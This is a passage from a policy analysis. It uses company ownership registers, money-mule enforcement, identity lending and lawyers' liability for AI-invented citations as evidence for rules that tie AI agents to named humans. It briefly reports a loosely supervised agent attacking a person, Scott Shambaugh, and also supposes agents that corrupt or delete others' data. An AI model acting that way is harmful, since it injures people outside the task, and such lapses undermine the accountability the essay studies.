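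Compulsory insurance for AI agents could have the same side effect. Insurers have little experience of how often an agent merges the wrong records, so they might charge a careful start-up as much as a careless one. Insurers in Texas could look up an operator's past violations, and a register that linked incidents to deployers would give insurers of agents a similar record.

The bonds were also small compared with the harm, covering only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). The accident model would lead us to expect little effect from bonds this small. But the bonds also forced small companies to find an outsider willing to vouch for them, and companies that could not had to pay the fee, sell their wells or leave. Part of the benefit may have come from this screening rather than from the amount of money at stake.

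### When dangerous work moves to smaller firms

Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that liability can also move hazardous production out of large companies. Alberini and Austin found in 2002 that strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. Akey and Appel cite both. The two claims are compatible, because stricter liability could lead companies that can pay damages to take more care while some of the riskiest work moves to companies that can't. A study of only the large companies would then overstate the improvement.

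*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) suggests that the drift continues in oil and gas. It found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value companies. The wells produce about as much after the transfer, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Nearly the reverse happened in Texas in 2002, when wells moved to larger companies with better records. Wells changed hands in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the new owner has to show that it can pay.

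An agent is much easier to transfer than an oil well. The furniture retailer could close its deployment on Friday and have a freelancer with almost no money running the same model on the same database on Monday. The freelancer would be correctly registered as the new deployer.

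## Registers of who really owns companies: what disclosure achieved

The freelancer could also run the agent through a newly formed company. Anyone the agent harmed could then find the company's name but might not find the human behind it. Police and tax authorities have had this problem with ordinary companies for decades, and many governments have responded with registers of beneficial owners. These registers closely parallel rules that tie AI agents to people, because both require a human name behind something that is easy to create and abandon. Ownership registers have also existed long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

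### How a company hides its owner

Around 2007, a Delaware shell company, one with no real business of its own, bought a mansion in Washington for $15 million in cash. Even the sellers did not know who owned the company. The *Washington Post* revealed a decade later that the owner was the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury’s pilot program on stemming the tide*.

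Company owners could easily hide their identities because nobody was required to ask who they were. *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) notes that some American states required less information to form a company than a library requires to issue a card.

Owners can hide even where the law requires their names. Suppose the furniture retailer's owner wants to run a risky agent secretly. One company runs the agent, a second company in another country owns the first, and a third company in yet another country owns the second. An investigator then needs information from all three registries and can't trace the owner if one refuses. Many rules also count people as beneficial owners only if they hold more than 25 per cent of a company, so an owner who splits the shares equally among five relatives may leave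 nobody to report.

The other common device is a nominee. A nominee director is named on the company's papers and signs what the real owner sends, and a nominee shareholder holds the shares under a private agreement. Some firms openly sell these services, which can be legal. A nominee used to conceal who is in charge is called a straw man.

A beneficial ownership register should stop owners from hiding behind layers of companies and nominees by requiring each company to report the person who ultimately owns it. But the company itself usually supplies the name, so a lot depends on whether anyone checks it and what happens to people who lie.

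### Shopping for an anonymous company

Many people form companies through specialist firms called corporate service providers, which are supposed to identify their customers under international standards. To test whether they do, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers for *Global Shell Games*, sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. According to IFC Review's *Global Shell Games*, the standard email was written as if from a consultant who wanted tax savings, limited liability and confidentiality, and it asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. Other versions hinted at corruption or terrorism, offered extra money, or mentioned the international rules.

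In 48 per cent of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had pressed the havens to adopt them.

The differences between emails are more useful for predicting how people respond to a naming rule. In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report that offering to pay a premium made providers less likely to comply, while a reminder of international law made no significant difference. Fewer providers answered customers who looked corrupt, but compliance also fell. Perhaps cautious firms ignored those emails, leaving the corrupt customer to deal mainly with careless firms.

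The experiment recorded what providers asked for, so it cannot show whether they would have spotted a forged passport. Still, the providers were real firms that thought they were dealing with real customers, which makes the results better evidence than a survey in which firms describe their own conduct. The main lesson for AI agents is about who collects the names, because a company that rents out agents would, like these providers, earn money from the people it had to identify. A regulator could test such companies in the same way, by posing as a deployer who would rather not give a name.

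### Cash buyers of American homes

In January 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, announced a reporting requirement for companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Banks already had to find out who was behind a company that wanted a mortgage, but a company that paid cash could avoid their questions. From March, title insurers, which protect buyers against rival claims to a property, had to report the beneficial owners of these cash buyers. Only the authorities could see the names. The first orders covered homes above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and above $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later extended them to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

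Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, compared weekly sales before and after FinCEN's first orders and concluded that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 per cent. The fall appeared across the country, including in places without an order. They suggested that buyers might have feared secret extensions of the policy. The fear was reasonable, since FinCEN reportedly issued a confidential order in 2018.

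Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi used the same Zillow property records over a longer period and found almost no effect. They think the earlier result came from misidentifying which buyers were companies. Hundtofte and Rantala had relied on a buyer-type code that missed some companies. When Collin and colleagues instead searched buyers' names for words that indicate a company, the sharp fall disappeared. A gap in the data is also a simpler explanation for why purchases seemed to collapse in counties with no disclosure requirement.

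The main analysis compared 18 counties that came under an order with counties not yet under one. The table converts the estimates into approximate percentages.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases by companies | −4% | −18% to +12% |
| Mortgage purchases by individuals | −6% | −24% to +16% |
| Banks' reports of suspicious activity | −3% | −7% to +2% |

The orders did not apply to individuals with mortgages, so the second row shows how much the market moved for other reasons. Company purchases dipped in Miami around the first announcement, but so did purchases by individuals with mortgages.

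Buyers also made no visible effort to stay below the reporting thresholds. In mid-2017, the threshold in Miami was $1 million, so a company could avoid the report by paying slightly less for a flat. New York's "mansion tax", a 1 per cent tax on homes that sell for $1 million or more, produces an obvious cluster of sales just under that price. Collin and colleagues found no such cluster at any of FinCEN's thresholds. Buyers apparently did not think it worth adjusting a price to keep a name out of a government file, although people do so to avoid a $10,000 tax.

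The result rules out a 70 per cent fall, but not a small deterrent effect. If one in ten cash purchases by companies involved dirty money and the orders drove away half of those buyers, total purchases would fall by 5 per cent, well within the plausible range. Collin and colleagues doubt that dirty money is too scarce to detect, because 37 per cent of the reports under the orders named someone whom a bank had also reported for suspicious activity. They acknowledge that this figure is hard to interpret, because banks report many innocent customers to protect themselves.

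### Filing a name, using it and preventing crime

Measured by filing, the property orders worked fairly well. Title insurers submitted 23,659 reports by August 2019, and Collin and colleagues estimate that these covered at most 89 per cent of eligible purchases. But FinCEN had examined only one of the 29 insurers, and nobody had to verify the reported owner's identity, so a buyer who wanted to stay hidden could name somebody else.

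The reports were of some use to investigators. Six law enforcement agencies and two joint task forces told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that they had used them, and nearly 7 per cent of the reports identified people or companies connected to open FBI cases. But FinCEN took more than two years to start sharing the information systematically. As of 2020, officials knew of no property the government had seized because of a report.

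Wrongdoing did not measurably fall, plausibly because of the lack of seizures. The property orders made owners somewhat easier to identify, but as far as buyers could see, nobody lost a house, so the chance of having to pay (q in the accident model) may hardly have risen. Brookings notes that FinCEN never promised deterrence and mainly wanted to gather information, so the programme may have been worthwhile by FinCEN's own standard.

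A government could easily confuse these outcomes when judging a register of AI agents. If 95 per cent of agents had a named human, the register would have succeeded in collecting names, and it might help investigators find witnesses after an accident. Neither fact would show that deployers had narrowed an agent's permissions or paid someone to check its work.

### Names that nobody checked

Britain's register of people with significant control opened in 2016. Most companies must name anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes, or controls them in some other way. The public can search the register for free. For most of its first decade, the registry, Companies House, generally accepted whatever companies entered. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness reported that about 4,000 of the listed owners were under the age of two.

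Some of these infants were probably typing errors, such as a company's formation date entered as the owner's date of birth. But a registry that accepts a two-year-old as an owner will also accept a plausible false name. Luxembourg had the same problem when it opened its register in 2019, and one entry listed a one-year-old as the owner of a major coal company.

Yet even unverified disclosure seems to have had a large effect on one type of British business, the Scottish limited partnership. These partnerships can own property and sign contracts in their own name, and for years they could do so without disclosing who controlled them. Money launderers took advantage of this. After the government extended the ownership rules to these partnerships in 2017, new registrations fell by more than 70 per cent "overnight", according to Brookings.

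Anonymity had clearly been a large part of the partnerships' appeal. But a count of registrations doesn't measure money laundering, because launderers who stopped using Scottish partnerships may have switched to something else, and some honest users may have left to avoid the paperwork. The contrast with the American property orders makes sense if the rule was easier to avoid in Scotland. Someone who wants an anonymous partnership can look for one in another country, but a flat in Miami is only for sale in Miami.

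### Britain starts checking identities

Company directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. They do this online or through an authorised agent, and receive a personal code that links them to their companies on the register. Companies House (2025) warns that directors who act without verifying break the law, and that owners who fail to verify may also be committing an offence. People already on the register had a transition period that ended on 17 November 2026.

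Between six and seven million existing directors and people with significant control had to verify their identity with Companies House, and progress was slow. Official figures in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) show that by the end of June 2026, with four and a half months left, 55 per cent of directors had done so, but only 42 per cent of people with significant control. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that the share of companies filing their annual confirmation statement on time dropped to 55 per cent, which suggests that the new requirement disrupted honest companies too.

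A simple oversight explains at least part of the gap between directors and owners, which looks suspicious because the register exists to reveal owners. According to *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, someone who is both a director and an owner verifies once but has to supply a code for each role, and many people overlook the second code.

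All these figures are about filing. Nobody has yet shown that verification reduced fraud or money laundering, and one year is probably too soon to show it. Verification should remove infants and invented people from the register and make it harder to use a stranger's name, but it cannot show that the verified person owns the company. A nominee with a genuine passport passes the check, and the furniture retailer's customer-service manager would pass the same check in a register of agents.

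Checking identities may still make nominees more expensive. Inventing a name is free, but a real person can expect questions from the police if the company turns out to be a fraud. Like the manager in the liability model, nominees who understand this will ask for more money, though not much more if they are poor or live far from the country investigating the fraud.

### Overseas companies and British property

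Britain went further with foreign companies that own land. A law passed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 requires overseas companies to identify their beneficial owners in a public register before they can buy property, and it also covers many existing holdings. The land registries refuse to record a purchase by an unregistered company, so a buyer who ignores the rule risks not getting full legal title. That penalty is more immediate than any that American buyers faced.

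*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by companies from other countries. Purchases from tax havens fell relative to the others, even when the researchers excluded some of the havens. They consider this consistent with disclosure making illicit investment more costly. The same team had found no effect in the United States using a similar method, so the British result probably does not reflect a general tendency to find effects.

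It is less clear which feature of the British law mattered, because the register was public and the penalty was practical. Sanctions on wealthy Russians, introduced at the same time, could also have discouraged some of the same buyers.

The register also has large gaps. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found that essential information about the owners was missing or hidden from the public for about 71 per cent of the properties held through overseas companies. Trusts are an important reason, because a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. A company can correctly report a professional trustee without the public learning who benefits from the house. If the law deterred buyers despite these gaps, some of them may have been unaware of the gaps or unwilling to rely on them.

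### Who may look at Europe's registers

The European Union required its members to open their ownership registers to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement, holding that public access to owners' details interfered too seriously with their privacy. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, quickly closed public access. Authorities kept their access, as did banks and others that have to check their customers. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering, and gives member states until July 2026 to put the access rules into national law.

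The ruling removed an informal check on accuracy. Outsiders could spot the infants listed as owners in Britain and Luxembourg because the registers were open, and official users may not have time to browse them. But an employee named on a form for an AI agent has a stronger claim to privacy than a company's owner, who chose to own the company and collects its profits. A register of agents could name the deploying company publicly and show the employee's name only to investigators, since customers do not need the employee's name to sue.

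### The United States empties its register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national database of company owners for use by law enforcement. Small companies began reporting in 2024, and several sued. In March 2025, while the lawsuits continued, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States and all American owners.

A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, upheld the law in December 2025, finding that it fell within Congress's power over commerce and was not an unreasonable search (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges on the first day of its 2026 term (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). Neither decision restored the reporting duty. On 11 August 2026, the Treasury announced a final rule that makes the exemption permanent (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends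 Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported.

On 27 October a coalition of 21 state attorneys general sued to stop the rule. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) reports that 99.9 per cent of businesses are now exempt and that the deletion is due by February 2027. The Treasury says the change relieves millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. The GAO was less sure, and in May it urged the Treasury to identify the risks the exemption creates and report them to Congress and law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Urges Treasury to Address ‘Gaps’ in Ownership Info* (2026).

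FinCEN wrote a permanent nationwide rule to replace the property orders, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down on 19 March 2026. The judge found that FinCEN had not explained why buying a home without a mortgage is suspicious in itself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). FinCEN appealed in May. A judge in Florida had earlier found the rule lawful, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* (2026).

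We can learn little from this history about whether the national database would have reduced crime, since it barely had time to operate. But the history does show how exposed a very broad register is to political attack. Millions of small businesses had to file so that the government could find a much smaller number of criminals, and the businesses complained about the cost. A rule that covered every agent in every business would invite the same complaint. Limiting the rule to agents that can move money or delete other people's data would reduce opposition and lose little of the benefit.

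### Where owners go instead

The American exemption also makes what remains of the law easy to avoid. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but an owner who wants to stay anonymous can form a Delaware company instead, because American companies do not have to report their owners, even foreign ones.

Owners seem to move their money when disclosure threatens them. Brookings cites research on tax havens whose banks had to start collecting information about the ultimate owners of accounts. Deposits fell by 11 to 22 per cent as people looked for safer places. From the haven's side, this looks like successful deterrence, but the world as a whole gains only if moving money is expensive or if some owners give up and declare it.

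Displacement can also inflate a register's estimated effect. Suppose tax-haven companies and other foreign companies each buy 1,000 British properties a year, and a new register leads 100 of the buyers using tax-haven companies to switch to other foreign companies. Tax-haven purchases fall to 900 and the others rise to 1,100. A study that compares the two groups finds a relative fall of 200, although the same people have bought the same 2,000 properties. The British result is therefore stronger evidence that tax-haven companies became less attractive to buyers than it is evidence that less dirty money reached British property.

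Collin and colleagues also looked for displacement after the American orders, checking whether buyers turned to trusts, foreign banks, or banks with a record of breaking the rules. They found no systematic shift, which is unsurprising if the orders worried hardly anyone.

AI agents can move even more easily, because a deployer who dislikes one country's register can rent a server in another. A rule will be harder to escape if it applies where the agent has to act, as the British property register does by controlling who can become the legal owner of land. The retailer's customer database could block any agent without a registered deployer, wherever the agent was running. A bank could do the same before allowing a payment.

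## Bank accounts in other people's names

Blocking unregistered agents helps only if the registered deployer is the person who runs the agent. Banks have had the same problem for decades. They identify almost every customer, yet criminals still move stolen money through other people's accounts.

### Real people with genuine papers

Know-your-customer checks start when someone applies for an account. The bank identifies the applicant, checks the name against an identity document and asks what the account is for. Afterwards it looks for payments that do not fit that purpose.

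The usual way round these checks is for a real person to open an account with genuine papers and let someone else use it. The bank then has a correct name, and police can quickly trace a stolen payment to that person. But the person they find usually did not plan the fraud, kept little of the money and may not know who took the rest, so whoever ran the fraud still does not have to answer for it.

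The Macau courts' June 2025 ruling *第397/2025號（刑事上訴案）* shows that the bank's check may achieve little. A man from mainland China opened ten accounts in his own name at three Macau banks and sold them to strangers. Three of the accounts, all at one bank, then received money from fraud victims. The appeal court treated this as money laundering, reasoning that after years of public warnings about lending accounts, he knew what the buyers might do with them.

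International standards tell banks to examine risky customers more closely. In *Banking Bad?*, a sequel to their experiment on firms that set up companies, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether banks do this. They formed real companies with different levels of apparent risk and emailed banks around the world to ask for accounts. The level of risk made little difference to how the banks responded. The experiment covered only the early contact between a bank and a company, so stricter checks might have followed. But a bank that hardly reacts to visible warning signs is unlikely to stop a student with a valid passport and no criminal record.

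### Many mules and few recruiters

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has helped run regular operations against money mules since 2016. The table is based on two banking associations' announcements of these operations. The first is AEB's *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017). For later years, the table uses three announcements by the European Banking Federation: one from 2021, *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

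| Operation | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, one week | 766 | 59 | 13 | 159 |
| 2021, eleven weeks | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022, eleven weeks | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023, several phases | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

One recruiter can use many mules, so the ratios do not prove that police went after the easy targets. The arrest figures also do not separate mules from recruiters. But even if everyone arrested in 2021 and 2023 was a mule, police arrested only about one in ten of the mules they identified, and they presumably failed to identify many others.

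The operations differed in length, so the table cannot show whether muling became more or less common. Police and banks stopped some of the money, including €17.5 million in 2022. That helps the victims, but when a payment is blocked, the recruiter may lose little more than the time it takes to find another account.

### China's prosecutions of account sellers

China's campaign has been much larger. In about four months to January 2021, prosecutors charged more than 8,000 people with trading phone cards and bank cards for use in online fraud, according to China Services Info's *Over 50,000 cybercrimes prosecuted since 2019*. Zheng Xinjian, a prosecution official, said online crime has three levels. People at the top supply tools and personal data, those in the middle run the frauds and illegal casinos, and those at the bottom handle the payments.

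Many account sellers faced a charge of "assisting information network criminal activities", which covers knowingly helping others commit crimes online. Sun Fei, a Beijing prosecutor, says in China Daily's *Prosecutions for telecoms, online fraudsters skyrocket* (2023) that some young people do not understand whether they are breaking the law and tacitly accept that fraudsters are using their cards. Chinese courts punished some 140,000 people for this offence between 2017 and 2021. China Daily reported that about 55 per cent of defendants were aged 18 to 28 and that most had provided payment services such as bank cards. The number of minors suspected of the offence rose from 236 in 2020 to nearly 5,500 in 2022, according to Caixin's *Chinese Minors Suspected of Aiding Telecom, Online Fraudsters Surge Twentyfold* (2023).

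In 2023, prosecutors charged more than 140,000 people with assisting, compared with just over 50,000 for telecom and online fraud itself (Xinhua's *China prosecutes over 50,000 people for telecom, online fraud in 2023*, 2024). Both numbers were still rising three years into the campaign, by 13.2 per cent for assisting and 63.5 per cent for fraud over the first eleven months of the year (Ukrainian News' *China sees increase in people prosecuted for telecom, online fraud*). More prosecutions can reflect more police work rather than more crime, but these figures don't suggest that fraudsters were running out of accounts.

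The number then fell to 31,622 in 2025, according to the annual work report that China's top prosecution office, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, gave to the national legislature. That was 61.7 per cent lower than in 2024, which implies a 2024 figure of about 82,600.

A senior official quoted in the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026) attributes the general fall in prosecutions to less crime and better prevention. Some account selling probably stopped, but prosecutors, judges and police also agreed on new guidance in 2025 on how to handle these cases, so a change in charging policy could explain much of the fall.

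Prosecutors might also have charged some account sellers with the related offence of concealing the proceeds of crime instead. Charges for that offence fell too, by 22.2 per cent to 100,449. Combined charges for the two offences fell by about 38 per cent, which is still a large drop but much smaller than the headline figure.

Official policy has become more lenient towards some of the youngest sellers. In January, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) published a guiding case about a minor suspected of using bank cards to help online criminals. The Procuratorate tells prosecutors to focus on whether the minor knew about the crimes. In suitable cases, they can suspend the charge for six to twelve months and drop it if the minor behaves well.

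### What happened to the organisers

The people who ran the frauds were much harder to catch. Chinese police said in Asia News Network's *Chinese authorities declare war on cybercriminals* that a group's main members usually live abroad and attract inexperienced young people with high pay. In one year, police broke up 39,000 gangs that traded phone and bank cards, but the leaders abroad could recruit more people.

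China eventually punished some of the organisers severely. Prosecutors charged 285 members of four crime families who had given armed protection to scam centres in northern Myanmar. In November and December 2025, courts sentenced 16 defendants from two of the families to immediate execution, 7 to death with a two-year reprieve and 16 to life imprisonment. Prosecutors also approved the arrest of 48,000 scam suspects sent back from northern Myanmar, according to Huanqiu's *最高检:严惩跨境电诈 批捕缅北集中遣返涉诈人员4.8万人* (2026). These cases depended on getting suspects out of Myanmar, and a list of Chinese account holders could not have achieved that.

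The best evidence on whether the campaign deterred account sellers would be the price of a lent account, which should rise if sellers became more afraid of prison. But the official Chinese and European figures cover suspects, charges and arrests, not prices or the number of accounts on offer. By these measures, a campaign could look very successful if it prosecuted many 20-year-olds, even if the price didn't change.

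### Singapore raises the penalties

Singapore has tried to make punishment more likely and more severe. Its police investigated more than 19,000 money mules from 2020 to 2022, but prosecutors charged fewer than 250, according to the country's Ministry of Home Affairs. One difficulty was proving that a mule knew about the crime. Parliament changed the law in 2023 so that carelessness can be enough to convict. It also made it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to hand over the login for Singpass, the national digital identity. Since 30 December 2025, courts have been able to order up to twelve strokes of the cane for people who supply scammers with accounts, phone cards or Singpass logins.

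At the old charging rate, mules risked little by lending an account. Suppose a mule would dislike a conviction as much as losing $20,000. With fewer than 250 charges for 19,000 investigations, even a mule already under investigation faced an expected penalty of about $260 at most. Doubling the penalty would raise that to about $530, while charging one mule in ten would raise it to $2,000. Mules who have never heard of a prosecution won't ask for even $260 to cover the risk, so publicity matters too. It is too early to tell whether caning has made accounts harder to obtain.

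The Singpass offence is the closest of these to a rule for AI agents. Someone who borrows a digital identity can act in the owner's name wherever organisations accept it, rather than just misuse one bank account. If a register of agents relied on a national digital identity, someone could use one borrowed login to register any number of agents in the owner's name.

### Lending an identity for remote work

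Some Americans have lent their identities to remote workers from North Korea, whom sanctions bar from American jobs. According to the US Justice Department, Minh Vong of Maryland showed a technology company his own driving licence and passport in an online interview. The company hired him, and people overseas did the work. At least thirteen companies paid more than $970,000 for work in his name. In December 2025, a court sentenced him to fifteen months in prison.

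In another case, three American men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to letting overseas workers use their identities. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. The three men received at least $59,000 between them, or roughly 5 per cent, and one made about $3,500. The men could go to prison, while the workers and the government that profited from their wages were out of prosecutors' reach.

The companies had more at stake than a bank does with a mule account, since a stranger was working inside their systems. They still missed the substitution because they had checked who applied for the job but not who later did the work. Registering an AI agent leaves the same gap, since an engineer could register an agent under a verified name and then let someone else choose its instructions and permissions.

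### Britain makes the banks pay

Britain makes banks bear some of the cost of fraud involving lent accounts. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into transferring money within the country. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money, often in a mule's account, bears half the cost.

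Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code, but banks that received stolen money had generally paid nothing. The new rule therefore gave every receiving bank a reason to care about mules. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the rule's first year.

Most of the 23 firms that supplied data had taken steps against incoming fraud. They monitored payments into accounts more closely, bought data that helps identify mule networks, and checked new applicants more strictly. Several froze suspicious money before it could move on, and some looked for "second-generation" mules, who receive money from other mules rather than from victims.

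Interviews suggest that the prospect of paying was a large part of the reason. At one firm that had not joined the voluntary code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls, and the firm called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast. A bank that already refunded its customers said that without the new rule it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time.

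| | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for the time of year, Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not improve at all. We would expect this pattern if the new rule worked by deterrence, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to pay under it.

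This does not prove that the rule worked, because the worst firms might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. The rule also applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group, and another law that took effect the same month gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million fall to its policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The figures also leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report, including many investment frauds.

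The British evidence is especially useful because it also covers a second policy. In October 2023, a year before the refund rule, the regulator began to publish how much fraud the largest banking groups handled and how much they refunded. Most firms mentioned this only when interviewers asked, and they used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors. There was no clear evidence that the worst performers lost more customers. Publicity embarrassed a few smaller firms, but firms attributed their spending on fraud controls much more to the duty to pay refunds.

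Critics in the payments industry say the rule is expensive and does not stop scams, according to Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026). That is too harsh, because fraud has fallen, but firms did spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. This leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Even that benefit may be smaller than it looks, because some fraud seems to have moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive because fraud would have grown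 without the rule.

Mules can also move between banks. One small firm told Frontier Economics that people it blocked opened accounts elsewhere, and called the process "endless". Banks share too little information to prevent this. Receiving banks also returned only 16 per cent of the money in eligible claims, so they were still not detecting many mules until the money had gone.

Splitting the cost of refunds equally between the banks weakens the incentive, as it did for the furniture retailer and its software vendor. Suppose an extra check on a new account costs £60 and prevents £100 of refunds on average. The check is worth making, but the receiving bank saves only £50, so it will skip it. The victim's bank would save the other £50, but it cannot inspect an account at another bank. Charging the receiving bank more would encourage better checks on mules, but it would also give the victim's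 bank less reason to warn its own customers.

### When a straw man is cheap

Using another person's name costs little when that person is poor or ill-informed, few people who lend their names get caught, and the person who benefits is out of reach. An anonymous operator of AI agents can take advantage of all these conditions. The operator could pay a student to register an agent, and the student would pass any identity check without knowing what the agent was for. If the agent then ruined someone's business, investigators would find the student, who would have no money and might know the operator only by a username.

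The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not need to use someone else's name, because nobody had asked for one. A register would have required a name. Someone running a "social experiment" would probably not pay a stranger several hundred dollars to pose as the owner, and might have supervised the agent better or not started it. An organised fraud that brings in millions could easily pay that amount. A register with good identity checks should therefore discourage careless hobbyists more than professional criminals.

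The furniture retailer would gain less from a straw man because it is an established company with money, and its customers can sue it no matter who is named on the form. The arrangement would also be hard to hide. Emails, payroll records and the engineers' memories would show who chose the agent's permissions, and a manager facing dismissal would have a strong reason to tell investigators.

The retailer can still easily find someone who does not understand the role. A junior employee may agree to be the named human as casually as some young people in China lent their bank cards, especially if the request comes from a boss. This would help the retailer if the law punished only the individual, or if the retailer cared more about public blame than damages. The retailer could also give the agent to a contractor with few assets, which would recreate the advantages of an anonymous operator under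 a real name.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) adapts a remedy from maritime law for cases where an owner can't be reached. Shipowners can hide behind shell companies in uncooperative countries, so courts can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay for the harm. A court could similarly take an agent's operating funds or stop its software, even if nobody had identified the owner.

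The remedy works for ships because a ship is valuable and can't be copied. An agent may hold almost no money, and its owner can start another copy within minutes. The companies that host agents or process their payments have more to lose and are easier to find, much like a British bank with a mule among its customers. If they had to pay for part of the damage, they would have a reason to find out who was really giving the instructions. They might also turn away honest customers who looked unusual, as some British firms now do with account applicants.

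## Where a named human already answers for AI output

Lawyers offer a more direct test of naming a human, because it is hard to file a brief through someone who is responsible in name only. A licensed lawyer has to sign the brief and answers for everything in it, including whatever an AI wrote. Courts can easily find and fine that lawyer, and can suspend them from practice. The lawyer also has control that the furniture retailer's manager lacks, because they can look up every citation before signing. If naming a human makes people careful with AI in any field, it should do so in law.

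### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes make up plausible facts, known as hallucinations, and in legal work they often make up cases. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began to collect court decisions about them. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that no court discussed.

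*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) held 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026, up from 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). Robert (2026) reported the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The quarterly count has fallen since then, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. The recent figures will probably rise somewhat, because Charlotin is still finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the number it lists for the fourth quarter so far.

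Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 (59 per cent) and lawyers for 587. Self-represented people also sign their filings, but they have no licence to lose, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have not imposed big fines on them.

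People who represent themselves in court could be a useful comparison group for lawyers, since they use similar tools in the same courts but face weaker penalties. If lawyers' AI-assisted filings contained far fewer invented cases, fear of sanctions might be one reason, along with legal training. But nobody knows how many filings by either group involved AI, so the rates can't be compared.

### Why the count cannot settle the question

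Because of the same gap, the growth of the database cannot show that deterrence has failed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2 per cent of them contain an invented case, and courts catch a quarter of those. The database gains 50 cases. The next year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, fear of sanctions cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent, and courts catch half. The database gains 250 cases, five times as many, although each brief is a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.

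The use of AI in court filings and the detection of its errors have both plausibly risen since 2023, but there are no good figures for either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This ratio understates the problem, because many of those cases involved no AI and courts miss some fabrications. A Texas judge quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding them.

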